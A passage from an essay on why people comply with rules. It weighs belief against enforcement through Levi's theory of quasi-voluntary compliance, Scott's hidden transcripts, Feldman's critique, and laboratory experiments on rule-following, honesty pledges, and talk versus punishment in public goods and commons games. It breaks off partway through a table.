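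The other difficulty is that an economist can too easily credit ideology with whatever compliance penalties fail to explain, which would make the theory impossible to refute. Testing it requires measuring what people believe separately from what they do. North did not expect ideology to make the state unnecessary. According to Levi's (1996) summary of North's work in *A State of Trust*, efficient markets depend on a state that enforces contracts.

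### Did the ruled believe?

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner examined whether subordinate classes held the ideology of those above them in feudal society, early capitalism and the capitalism of their own day. They concluded that these classes rarely had. Medieval rulers lacked the means to teach peasants much of it. Church doctrine on marriage and legitimate birth mattered more to landowning families than to peasants, because landowners needed undisputed heirs to keep their estates together. Modern states have mass schooling and broadcasting, but the ruling ideas had become less coherent by the time these existed.

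On this account, a dominant ideology mainly held the dominant class together. Subordinate classes complied largely because they had to earn a living, which Marx had called the dull compulsion of economic relations. This fits Hume's argument well, since the people who needed to believe were the ones in charge. But economic need explains why a worker turns up at the factory every morning better than it explains why the worker would keep a rule that no one checks.

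The political scientist James C. Scott thought that in such cases people often break the rule. In the late 1970s he lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia where the authorities collected an Islamic tithe on the harvest. Hardly anyone opposed it openly. Farmers understated how much land they had planted, or handed over damp grain with stones in it, so the collectors received only a fraction of what was due. Among themselves, villagers complained that none of the money came back to the local poor.

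In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott generalised from cases like this. Subordinates perform deference in front of the powerful (the "public transcript") but say something quite different among themselves (the "hidden transcript"). An official who saw only the performance would conclude that the villagers accepted the tithe. Scott also distinguished two claims about ideology that its defenders often treat as one. In the thick version, subordinates believe that their position is just, while in the thin version they believe only that it is inevitable. He thought the thick version untenable and had doubts about the thin one too.

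Neither book shows that shared belief never produces compliance. Scott's hidden transcripts may also be partly showing off, since a villager who grumbles about the tithe to friends still has an audience. And people break rules for reasons other than dissent. Levi lists tax evasion and shirking as ways people resist a government, but adds that they sometimes reflect only greed, laziness or ignorance. The two books do, however, undermine any inference from public quiet to private acceptance. A researcher would learn more about whether villagers accept the tithe by weighing the grain they hand over than by noting whether they complain in public.

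### Levi and the willing taxpayer

The American political scientist Margaret Levi gives both belief and force a specific role in her theory of compliance, which she set out in *Creating Compliance*, a chapter of *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). The book's cases range from taxation in republican Rome to the Australian income tax. In her theory, the willingness behind quasi-voluntary compliance comes from confidence in the government and a sense of obligation.

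Taxpayers must think both that the ruler is keeping the bargain, by delivering what the government promised through procedures they regard as fair, and that other people are paying. The second condition requires a government that is able and willing to coerce free riders into paying. As Levi writes, "Those who choose not to be free riders are eager not to become suckers." Scholz extends the idea in what Scholz calls an adaptive contractarian perspective, in which a citizen's willingness to obey the tax law depends on whether the government and other citizens meet their own obligations.

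As with Granovetter's thresholds, a great deal can depend on a few people. Suppose a district has 100 households, and ten of them will pay a tax only if forced. The other 90 are willing to pay if cheating stays limited. Thirty will pay as long as no more than five households cheat, another thirty as long as no more than 20 do, and the last thirty as long as no more than 50 do.

| Step, with no enforcement | Households not paying |
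|---|---|
| The ten unwilling households cheat | 10 |
| Households that tolerate only 5 cheats stop paying | 40 |
| Households that tolerate only 20 stop paying | 70 |
| Households that tolerate only 50 stop paying | 100 |

If the authorities can make five of the ten pay, only five cheats remain, and all 90 willing households keep paying. None of those 90 needs to fear a penalty. They could truthfully say that they pay because the tax is fair and everyone does their share. Yet if the authorities abolished the tax inspectorate, all of them would eventually stop. The majority's willing compliance therefore depends on enforcement against a minority. People must also see this enforcement, or at least believe it happens, because catching five cheats in secret would not reassure the others.

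Tyler and Mentovich warn that governing people through threats can undermine their own commitment to the rules, while Levi argues that coercion strengthens it. Both could be right, because a willing taxpayer may resent a threatening letter but welcome the news that a notorious evader has had to pay.

Australia in the 1970s shows how uneven coercion can undermine compliance with taxes. Employers withheld tax from workers' wages, so workers could hardly avoid paying, while the well-off evaded tax easily. Levi and colleagues describe how workers protested against this system. As evidence of evasion spread, compliance fell and tax revolts broke out. According to Levi, Prime Minister Robert Hawke later had to hold something close to a small constitutional convention to renegotiate the terms of taxation. Levi and colleagues note that the French economist and minister Turgot had a similar concern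 in 1775. He worried that unequal taxes had made taxpayers too distrustful of one another and of the government to accept his plan for reforming rural administration.

Divided societies are a harder case for the theory, because a government may keep its bargain with one group and break it with another. Levi compares how young men responded when Canada asked for volunteers in the world wars. English speakers volunteered in large numbers, while French speakers resisted. French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and that the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada itself was invaded. They also feared receiving orders in a language some of them could not understand. The comparison suggests that beliefs about a government affect people's willingness to cooperate even at great personal risk. But it cannot fully separate belief from interest,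 because serving was a worse bargain for a recruit who could not understand his orders.

Fair procedures may not be enough for a group that expects to keep losing. In *A State of Trust* Levi observes that the people of Quebec know they will lose every federal vote that divides French from English speakers, and that they have no veto. Elections reassure losers partly because the losers expect to win sometimes. A government can try to reassure a group it has wronged by offering special guarantees or compensation, but other citizens may then decide that it is treating them unfairly.

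Levi has since revised the theory to distinguish trust from legitimacy. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* she describes three kinds of citizen:

| What the citizen believes about the government | When the citizen complies |
|---|---|
| Neither trustworthy nor legitimate | Only under coercion |
| Trustworthy | If the government makes free riders comply |
| Trustworthy and legitimate | Without coercion, and without assurance that others will comply |

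Persuasion could replace enforcement only with citizens of the type in the last row. Levi thinks a government needs more than good services and honest officials to create such citizens. It also has to justify its actions by principles that the population shares, and she suspects that such principles take hold only through open debate, both in a country's founding period and afterwards.

Margaret Levi's closest examples of compliance without enforcement come from dockworkers' unions that she studied with John Ahlquist. Members refused to load ships in protest at Japan's invasion of Manchuria in the 1930s and at South African apartheid in the 1980s, and risked their pay, their jobs and even jail. The unions argued over the evidence and held direct votes before acting, and nearly everyone went along with the result, including those who had disagreed. The boycotts are impressive as persuasion,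 since members gained nothing material from them. They are weaker evidence that people comply without any enforcement, because dockers work side by side and a man who loaded a boycotted ship would have had to face the others the next day.

Levi concedes that varying these beliefs experimentally is overwhelmingly difficult. In most of her tax cases, the state could have punished anyone who refused to pay. Her cases are therefore much better evidence that willing compliance depends on fairness than of how many people belong in the last row.

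### Should a state try to change beliefs?

Some people would prefer that governments not try to persuade citizens to comply without penalties, even if they could succeed. Yuval Feldman, a legal scholar sympathetic to voluntary compliance, argues in *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?* that a state relying on penalties has to change only what people do. A camera on the deck of a fishing boat, for example, leaves the skipper free to think that the landing obligation is idiotic. If the state relies on people believing in the law, Feldman argues, it must also change what they believe, which is "a far more problematic process from many points of view".

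Feldman worries partly about where the need for belief would lead. People differ in how readily they comply, so a government without penalties would have to convince as many of them as possible. It might start by telling taxpayers where their money goes, then explain why the law is right, and end up feeling responsible for bringing public attitudes into line with its policies. A regime that depended entirely on goodwill might alternate between propaganda and appeasement. Successful persuasion would also carry risks, because citizens who became zealous about protecting the environment might start punishing firms that had obeyed every environmental law. Such informal punishment has no rules of evidence and nobody to keep it proportionate.

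Feldman does not extend the objection to every attempt at persuasion. It does not apply when a state fits its laws to values the public already holds. Treating people fairly may also make them more willing to comply, so a government does not always have to change their attitudes. During the COVID pandemic, Feldman notes, governments had to show people who wanted to travel and socialise how non-compliance would undermine public health. He would rather governments encouraged reflection than simply steered behaviour.

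The reply is that threatening people can be more disrespectful than trying to persuade them. Hegel complained in the 1820s that justifying punishment as a threat treats a human being like a dog at which someone raises a stick. Someone who offers a reason assumes that the listener can judge it and might reject it. On this view, Feldman is wrong that the slide towards brainwashing starts when a state explains the reasoning behind its laws. A government that fines people without explaining why intrudes less on their beliefs, but only because it does not care whether they agree.

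This reply defends reasons that the government offers openly, but not propaganda. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test for telling the two apart: people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. A state that owned every newspaper would fail this test, however sincere its citizens' belief in it. State schools are a harder case, because they teach children both to respect the law and to criticise it.

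Offering reasons respects people only if they can reject them. Suppose ten bar owners hear the council's case for closing at eleven, and nine accept it but one does not. If the council can impose fines, it can stop arguing and make the tenth owner close on time, whatever the owner thinks of the rule. With only persuasion, it must either let the bar stay open or keep trying to change the owner's mind. Feldman's objection is therefore strongest against persuasion as a complete replacement for enforcement, especially for a rule that fails unless everyone keeps it.

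## Experiments on individuals: obeying rules that nobody enforces

Levi's tax cases don't show how many people would obey a rule without a penalty. An experimenter can test this by inventing a rule, leaving it unenforced and paying people to break it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) did this in *Why people follow rules*, in a series of experiments with 14,034 participants. They recruited most participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

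### Waiting at a red light

In the basic task, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then over a finishing line. The participant starts with 20 units of money, worth one dollar in total, and loses a unit every second. The light turns green after 12 seconds, but the circle can go through at any time. Participants read in the instructions that they will earn the most by going as fast as possible, and that "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green." The instructions include no reason for the rule. Participants act alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule harms nobody and has no penalty.

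Waiting at the traffic light cost participants about half of what they could have earned, yet 70% waited. By comparison, people give up 28% on average in dictator games, where one person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Compliance fell to 58% when participants first had to answer questions about what they would earn by waiting and by going, so some of the 70% had probably not noticed how much money they were giving up. It was 60% when a grey area and a cross replaced the traffic light, which ruled out habits learned on the road. In a laboratory at the University of Nottingham, 60% of 103 students also waited.

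Gächter and colleagues distinguish four motives for following a rule: respect for the rule itself, incentives such as fines, concern for other people, and social expectations. Social expectations are beliefs about what others do and approve of, and people can hold them even when nobody is watching. In the basic task, the incentives favour breaking the rule and nobody else is affected, so only respect for the rule and social expectations could have made people wait.

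To separate these two motives, the experimenters asked some participants what they would do in five scenarios, ranging from one where at most 20% of others obeyed to one where more than 80% did. They asked another group the same question, but varied how many others disapproved of breaking the rule.

| Participant's choices across the five scenarios | Scenarios vary how many others obey | Scenarios vary how many others disapprove of a breach |
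|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 20% | 19% |
| Never obeys | 34% | 29% |
| Obeys once enough others obey or disapprove | 31% | 30% |
| Other patterns | 15% | 22% |

Combining these answers with a later repeat, Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23% of people obey the rule regardless of what others do or think. This is the closest anyone has come to counting Levi's citizens who comply without coercion or any assurance about their neighbours. The match is loose, though, because respecting an experimenter's instruction for twelve seconds is a much smaller commitment than believing in a government's right to rule.

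The high baseline is encouraging for anyone hoping to rely on persuasion. More than half of the participants gave up money to obey a pointless rule after only reading it, and a speaker could usually give reasons for a real rule. But no participant heard an argument for the rule, so the experiments cannot show how many more people an argument would persuade.

Roughly three in ten people never obeyed the rule, even when told to suppose that nearly everyone else obeyed it or condemned breaking it. Such differences between people seem to last. Gächter and colleagues cite a similar task in which the rule was to put balls into the bucket that paid less. When researchers ran it twice with the same people, a month apart, 61% and then 62% followed the rule, and individuals' tendency to follow it was stable. A compliance rate of 60% may be useful for a rule against litter, but it is far too low for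 a rule that fails unless everyone keeps it. If ten people each had a 60% chance of complying, all ten would comply less than once in a hundred tries.

### Good and bad examples

Outside the laboratory, people often see whether others obey. In another experiment, participants did the task once alone and then again with zero to six peers, which were circles replaying the moves of earlier participants. Of those who had no peers in the second round, 77% obeyed. Watching peers who all obeyed made no significant difference. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more peers cut compliance by about 8 percentage points. When all six peers broke the rule, 55% of participants still obeyed.

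Bad examples therefore influenced behaviour more than good ones did, at least where most people were already obeying. Some of their effect lasted into a third round, which everyone did alone. Participants who had seen every peer break the rule were about 12 percentage points more likely to break it in that round than those who had seen none do so. The bad examples may have worked partly by changing people's sense of what was acceptable. About one onlooker in ten thought that most people would find breaking the rule appropriate, but among onlookers who had watched six peers break it, 42% thought so. Nearly all of them still thought it appropriate to wait.

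A compliance rate of 55% after six bad examples is impressive, but these participants saw bad examples on only one occasion. They never had to wait at the light day after day while others drove through it, and they lost nothing when others did.

Economists usually study that kind of loss with a public goods game, in which each member of a group chooses how much money to put into a common pot that benefits all of them, much as the ten firms choose whether to treat their waste. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had subjects play such a game once and state how much they would contribute for each average contribution the others might make. A third of the subjects were free riders and half were conditional cooperators. In other studies, the share of conditional cooperators ranged from 25% to 62%, according to *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?*,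 so the share in one laboratory is a poor guide to the share in a fishing fleet.

Cooperation can also decline among conditional cooperators when nobody free rides. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the usual decline in contributions over repeated rounds to people who want to match others but give slightly less. If everyone gave 10 in the first round and then 80% of what the others had just given, contributions would fall to 8, then 6.4, and to about 3.3 by the sixth round, even though everyone could sincerely claim to be responding to the others.

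### Adding a punishment

Gächter and colleagues also added motives to the traffic-light task one at a time, with about 500 new participants in each version. In a repeat of the basic task, 55% obeyed the rule. When breaking it cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% obeyed. The experimenters then kept the donation and added a 10% chance that the software would take all of a rule-breaker's money from that round. Compliance barely changed, at 62%. When the chance was 90%, compliance rose to 78%.

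The formula m + pF helps explain why the weaker threat failed. Suppose a participant would finish with 16 units by breaking the rule and 8 by waiting. The temptation is 8 units, and a 10% chance of losing 16 offsets only 1.6 of it. A 90% chance means an average loss of 14.4, so waiting is the better choice. Both versions had the same penalty and differed only in the chance of suffering it. This fits the evidence reviewed in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* that people respond more to the likelihood of detection than to the severity of the punishment.

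A threat can only change the behaviour of people who would otherwise break the rule, so comparing the 16 points that punishment added with the 55% who obeyed unprompted understates the effect of enforcement. Under the weak threat 38% broke the rule, and under the strong one 22% did, so the strong threat in effect won over about two in five of those who would otherwise have broken it. Persuasion would have to win over the same people, who by definition do not obey the rule on its own.

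Still, more than a fifth of the participants broke the rule when they had a 90% chance of losing everything for it. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some were gambling on the other 10%, and that others went through the light because they expected others to. About 6% said they would break the rule in every scenario, perhaps out of defiance. At a compliance rate of 78%, ten people would all comply only about 8% of the time, so a rule that needs everyone to comply would usually fail even with this much enforcement.

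The strong threat also raised the share of people who would obey whatever others did or thought, from about a quarter in the basic task to 57%. Some of them presumably obeyed out of fear of losing their money rather than respect for the rule, but the result supports Levi's view that credible coercion can keep people complying when they see others cheat. It does not show how the threat would work on a rule that harms nobody when broken, because both punishment versions also included the lost donation.

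### Promises compared with fines

A regulator that cannot check what people do might ask them to promise to be honest. Pe'er and Feldman tested this in *Honesty Pledges for the Behavioral Regulation of Dishonesty*, using ten arithmetic problems, each shown for 20 seconds. Some participants had to enter the solution to earn a bonus, while others could cheat because they only had to report that they had solved the problem. Another group could also cheat, but first had to retype a pledge to report honestly and was told that 10% of reports might be audited. The last group in the table made the same pledge and was told that anyone who failed an audit would lose the whole bonus.

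| Group | Problems solved or reported as solved, 480 participants | Same measure, 1,158 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Had to enter the solution | 32% | 28% |
| Reported without a pledge | 63% | 60% |
| Pledge | 49% | 49% |
| Pledge and fine | 52% | 38% |

The group that had to enter solutions shows roughly how many problems people could really solve, and anything claimed above that is cheating. In the larger experiment, the pledge cut cheating from 32 points to 21, or by about a third, and the pledge and fine together cut it to 10. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Using Ex-ante Pledges to Reduce Dishonesty and Improve Regulation* reports that a fine without a pledge also cut cheating by about a third. Retyping a one-sentence pledge therefore worked about as well as the threat of losing everything, and adding the fine did not weaken the pledge. In the smaller experiment, adding a fine to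 the pledge made no real difference. When Pe’er and Feldman repeated that experiment a year later with 297 of the same people, the pledge worked about as well as before.

This fine worked even though a 10% chance of punishment had no effect at the traffic light. This may be because a participant at the light could break the rule only once per round, whereas someone who lied about five problems out of ten would have had a 40 to 50% chance of being caught at least once.

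People who made the pledge knew about the audits and may have feared a penalty that nobody had mentioned, so the pledge did not test conscience alone. *Imagine you could lie for $100 and no one would ever know*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes a study that avoids this problem. Researchers at the school asked more than 7,000 people in Norway and the United States to guess a number privately and then say whether it had come up, with a prize of $100 (or 1,000 kroner) for saying that it had. About one in four lied. Asking people to promise to tell the truth reduced lying by a quarter.

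Whether a pledge works depends on how people make it. *How pledges reduce dishonesty* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) found that pledges mostly fail when people only read them and do not identify themselves. Promises can also change how people cheat. In the experiment reported in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026), oaths made people much more truthful, but those who broke them tended to be ambiguous instead of telling lies that could be exposed. A regulator who relied on sworn reports might therefore receive fewer false reports but more that were too vague to disprove.

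It remains unclear whether pledges work on the people who most need them. The Israel Democracy Institute says in a policy summary that a pledge had no significant effect on participants with little inclination to follow rules, while a fine affected everyone about equally. *Honesty pledges for the behaviorally-based regulation of dishonesty* (Peer and Feldman, 2021), the journal article on the experiments, reports that pledges did affect such people, as well as "brazen liars" who cheated on nearly everything. The article probably deserves more weight than the summary, but the disagreement matters because whether a state can do without fines depends on how this group responds to pledges.

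### Who gains when a state relies on goodwill

Feldman thinks this group matters a great deal, even though his own experiments give some of the best evidence for pledges. In *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?* he argues that people differ more in their conscience than in their response to a price, so replacing fines with trust widens the gap between those who comply and those who do not. Israel, for example, lets some low-risk businesses open with a temporary permit if they declare that they will follow the rules. An honest café owner who signs the declaration still pays for fire extinguishers, while a dishonest competitor who signs it saves the money and can charge less for coffee.

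Feldman cites an experiment in which 134 people divided money with a partner. People who scored high on a personality scale for honesty and humility offered a fair share whether or not the partner could retaliate. Low scorers made fairer offers only when the partner could. Removing the power to retaliate would not have reduced what the high scorers' partners received, but it would have let low scorers profit from their lack of goodwill.

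Noncompliance may then spread to conditional cooperators, as in Granovetter's threshold model. Feldman adds that they may stop complying even if hardly anyone is cheating, because they assume that others are taking advantage of the lighter supervision. He expects this reaction to be strong for taxes and weaker for environmental rules, which many people follow regardless of what others do.

Some people break a shared rule because their group never adopted it. Secular Jews in Israel generally do not drive on Yom Kippur, although no law forbids it, and children cycle on the empty roads. About a fifth of Israel's population is Arab and does not observe the custom, and Feldman reports fatal collisions in recent years. Because most people comply, the children stop looking out for cars, which makes the remaining cars more dangerous. The people who drive are not exploiting anyone's trust, so appeals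 to conscience or reciprocity would not address their reason for driving.

Feldman still favours trust as a long-term strategy. In the *Author's Note* to his book, he says that regulators should decide where to rely on it by considering, among other things, how many people must comply and how serious the consequences would be if that trust were misplaced.

### Higher stakes and organised opposition

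Participants at the traffic light could lose about half a dollar by obeying. It is uncertain whether people would still obey if they stood to lose more. Feldman describes an experiment in which people played a chief executive who could earn more by misreporting a firm's profits. About a third told the truth even though it cost them money, but the share fell as honesty became more expensive. However, *Competing under oath* (2025) found that pledges still reduced cheating when participants competed with one another for higher stakes. Outside the laboratory, Bhanot (2017), in *Cheap Promises*, found that honour pledges had minimal effect on repayment among 4,883 first-time borrowers from an online lender. A promise does not give a borrower the money to repay, or compensate a skipper who might lose the rest of the season by obeying the landing obligation.

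The participants also decided alone. Their peers at the traffic light were recordings, which could not argue with them or plan with them to ignore the rule. Group members who can talk might hold each other to the rule or help each other find excuses for breaking it, and an experiment on isolated individuals cannot show which.

Above all, no organised group, such as a trade association or a rival authority, told participants that the rules were unfair or that they should break them. Nearly 80% of the onlookers thought most people would regard waiting at the red light as very appropriate. Groups with conflicting interests rarely agree that much about a rule that divides them. Gächter and colleagues came closest to testing a contested rule in the scenario where at most a fifth of other people disapproved of breaking it. There, 35% of participants obeyed, but even they did not have to defy a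 group of their own that wanted the rule broken.

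## Experiments on groups: talk and punishment compared

People who drove through the red light harmed nobody, and they had nobody to talk to. In experiments on groups, breaking the rule costs the other members money, and members can often discuss the rule beforehand or punish whoever breaks it afterwards. Experimenters can run the same game with talk, punishment, both or neither, and so compare persuasion and enforcement more directly than anyone can outside the laboratory.

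### Two games

Most of these experiments use one of two games. In the public goods game, which Fischbacher and colleagues used to identify conditional cooperators, the experimenter multiplies what players put into a common pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. A player loses money by giving if each euro they put in brings them back less than a euro, as it does for the ten firms on the lake.

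In a common-pool game, players take from a shared resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom ran a well-known version with James Walker and Roy Gardner. In each round, eight players received tokens and divided them between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and the common pool. A token in the pool paid 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token that anyone had put there. Each additional token lowered the return on all of them, just as each additional fishing boat leaves fewer fish for the others.

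| Tokens in the pool | Return per token (cents) | Group's gain over the safe investment (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 324 |
| 64 | 7 | 128 |
| 72 | 5 | 0 |

The group earns the most when its eight players put a total of 36 tokens in the pool, or 4.5 each. From there, a player who adds one more token gains between 7 and 8 cents, while the other seven together lose slightly more. If all eight consider only their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens, and the group gets about 40% of the possible gain.

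### Words, fines and both

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used this game to test Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. Some groups could talk face to face, once or before every round, but their agreements were not binding. In other groups, players could pay a fee to fine one another. A third set of groups could talk once and then use fines. The table shows the results for players with 25 tokens each, as a share of the 324 cents they could have gained.

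| Condition | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines alone | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |
| One discussion, fines rejected by the group | 56% | 56% |

Players who could neither talk nor fine each other earned even less than purely selfish players should have. A single conversation more than doubled their earnings, although standard theory gives them no reason to keep an agreement. Players who could fine but not talk showed more restraint, but they spent so much on fining each other that they would have been better off without fines. Hobbes was therefore wrong that agreements are useless without enforcement, at least for eight people in a room, and he overestimated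 how well punishment works when people have not agreed when to use it.

He was right that talk alone falls short. After one discussion, groups still missed nearly half of the possible gain, and fines they had chosen themselves recovered most of it. Groups that voted for fines may already have been more determined to cooperate, so the vote may explain only part of the improvement. Agreements were also harder to keep when the temptation to cheat was larger. Repeated discussion secured almost the whole gain when each player had only 10 tokens, but with 25 tokens each, one cheat could do far more damage.

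It is unclear whether the talking groups pass the test for replacing enforcement, because they complied without fines but may still have faced other penalties. The game went on for many rounds, so a player who cheated risked ending an agreement that was worth money. Players saw only the total in the pool and could not tell who had cheated, but they could still scold the unidentified cheater in the next discussion. Talk and enforcement are even harder to separate outside the laboratory. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1991), in a conference version of the same paper, point out that fishers, irrigators and herders who govern their own commons also watch each other and punish those who break their commitments.

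Later experiments also found that fines work poorly without talk, but results differ on how much fines add to talk. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, noted that punishment by fellow players had mostly succeeded in games where every contribution was worth the same, however much others gave. They used a game in which the return on each contribution changes with the total contributed, as in a real fishery. Punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not the players could also make agreements. Non-binding talk worked much better. By contrast, Ostrom and colleagues found that adding fines to a single discussion helped a great deal.

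*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes another commons experiment, which Ostrom and others ran on computers at Arizona State University and Indiana University. Players steered avatars around a shared field to collect tokens. They often paid to punish each other, but punishment increased the harvest only when they could also talk.

### Pooling the experiments

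Researchers have run enough of these games to average the results. They usually report an effect size called d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means the average case with talk shows more cooperation than about 84% of cases without it.

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 effect sizes for communication and found a d of 1.01. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) pooled 187 effect sizes for incentives.

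| What players could do | Effect on cooperation (d) |
|---|---|
| Talk face to face | 1.21 |
| Exchange written messages | 0.46 |
| Punish, or face punishment | 0.70 |
| Reward, or earn rewards | 0.51 |

Balliet and colleagues also found that punishment and reward worked better when people had to pay to administer them than when they were free. They had predicted this because someone who pays to punish a cheat seems to care about the group, whereas someone who punishes for free might be acting only out of spite or a liking for power. If they are right, part of a fine's effect depends on what people believe about the person imposing it. Punishment was also more effective when the same people kept playing together. It worked equally well whether fellow players or a central authority imposed it, although the researchers had expected people to respond better to their peers.

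The table's values of d, 1.21 for face-to-face talk and 0.70 for punishment, don't show that talk works better. One reason is that d depends on how varied the participants are. Suppose talk and fines each raise the average contribution by 4 tokens. If contributions have a standard deviation of 4 in the talk experiments, but 8 in the fines experiments because the participants are more varied, d is 1 for talk and 0.5 for fines. The categories are also broad. "Punishment" covers everything from a trivial fine to a ruinous one, and "communication" covers everything from one note to a long argument before every round. A bigger fine or a longer meeting would give a different result.

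Also, d measures cooperation but not the cost of getting it, as Balliet and colleagues warn. In Ostrom's experiment, fines without talk raised the players' gain from 21% to 37% before costs, so a pooled study of cooperation would probably count them as a success, although the players' gain after costs was only 9%. Finally, experimenters may leave disappointing results unpublished, and how often they do so may differ between talk and fines.

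Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, analyzed both kinds of experiment together, covering six decades and 229,528 participants. Of the nine features of the games they tested, sanctions and communication raised cooperation the most. They also found more cooperation where interests conflicted less. "Conflict of interests" here means the gap between what benefits the individual and what benefits the group, which widens, for example, when a firm's cost of treating its waste rises from 2 to 6. When the gap is smaller, people gain less by cheating and so are easier to persuade. The term does not refer to players disagreeing about which rule to have, and most of the pooled experiments contain no such disagreement.

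### Fourteen features at once

In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of comparing unlike studies by running all the games themselves, with the same software and the same kinds of participants. They varied 14 features of the public goods game together, including the size of the group (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the return on contributions and whether players could use a chat window. The 7,100 participants played in 360 conditions. Each condition with punishment was paired with an otherwise identical one without it.

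In the first wave of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money but reduced what groups earned. On a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everyone contributes everything), earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 once the costs of punishing were included. In a second wave, with conditions the researchers had chosen at random and registered in advance, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop only just small enough to be due to chance.

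Results varied widely around these averages. Punishment raised earnings from 0.56 to 0.80 in one cluster of conditions and cut them from 0.78 to 0.44 in another. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict how groups with punishment would do in the second. To find out which features mattered, they scrambled the data on one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling whether players could chat increased the error by 60%. The next most important feature, whether players' money started in their own accounts or in the common pot, increased it by 18%. Scrambling how much a punishment took away for each coin spent on it barely changed the error.

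This ranking shows that punishment works much better in groups that can talk, but it does not measure what talk achieves on its own. Longer games, for example, made punishment more effective only where players could chat. The researchers suggest that players use talk to agree on what counts as an offence, so they punish more consistently, retaliate less and eventually need to punish less often. That would explain why groups in Ostrom's experiment did so badly with fines they had never discussed.

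The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to make the same forecasts as the model, and the model was more accurate than every one of them. The academics did no better than the laypeople, which is a reason to be cautious about advising a government on the basis of one of these experiments. The participants came from two online recruitment sites, and punishment affects groups differently in different societies, so the range of effects may be even wider than the study found.

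### When members disagree about fair shares

The players in the classic games are interchangeable. Once they have agreed to put 36 tokens in the pool, they hardly need to discuss who puts in how many, because equal shares suit everyone. In most real groups, members differ. Suppose four of the eight players have three times as many tokens as the other four. Equal shares would still let each player put in 4.5 tokens, while shares proportional to wealth would let each rich player put in 6.75 and each poor one 2.25. Either scheme would preserve the pool, and each rests on a defensible principle.

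Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), in *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, gave players unequal budgets for using a shared resource, so any agreement had to settle how much each player would get. In one version, chance determined who got the large budgets. In another, players bid for them at auction, which gave the winners an argument for a larger share. In a third, players did not know each other's budgets. Talk still raised earnings substantially. Disagreement over shares therefore need not ruin an agreement, as long as everyone can gain from restraint.

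Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, studied a conflict that was harder to resolve. They put 240 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of six and gave each student €40. Each group had to invest a total of €120 over ten rounds. If it fell short, everyone had a 50% chance of losing whatever money they had left. In the unequal groups, a computer made the choices for the first three rounds, taking €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three. The players then made their own choices, with €84 still to invest. In some groups, players could twice make a non-binding announcement of how much they intended to give.

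| Outcome in an unequal group | Each rich player keeps | Each poor player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives any more | €20 on average | €14 on average |
| Everyone gives €2 a round | €26 | €14 |
| The rich give enough to equalise final wealth | €20 | €20 |

If everyone gave the same from then on, the rich would get all of the gain, and the poor would do no better than by gambling. If the group equalised everyone's final wealth, the poor would get all of it. Both sides could gain only from an arrangement between these two, and they had to find one without talking. The number of groups that reached €120, out of ten in each condition, was as follows.

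| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 | 7 |
| Unequal groups | 2 | 6 |

Pledges seem to have helped most in unequal groups, but each condition had only ten groups. Even if pledges made no difference, an improvement from two successes to at least six would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

Individual players' contributions suggest that unequal groups succeeded because the rich offered a better split early enough for the others to believe in it, rather than because the poor accepted an unfavourable one. In the first round they controlled, rich players gave €3.17 on average in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had given about the same amount, roughly €20 each, including what the computer had taken. In failed groups, the poor had given €18.17 and the rich only €12.83.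 Talk probably helped by making the rich players' offer visible. The offer was partly compensation, so a group whose rich members had nothing to spare could not have succeeded this way.

Tavoni and colleagues also asked the players whether the rich should contribute more. Of the poor players, 90% agreed, compared with 62% of the rich. Players had held these randomly assigned roles for only a few minutes, but their views of fairness already leaned towards their own interests. An appeal to fairness is therefore likely to mean different things to each side, which makes it harder to win agreement that way.

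Wang and colleagues show why the type of rule matters. Pairs of students in Beijing played a game in which both received 20 units if they jointly contributed enough, and nothing from the pot otherwise. When one player had 36 units and the other 12, and their contributions were equally productive, they had to contribute 24 units between them.

| | Player with 36 ends with | Player with 12 ends with |
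|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 36 | 12 |
| Each gives 12 | 44 | 20 |
| Each gives half | 38 | 26 |

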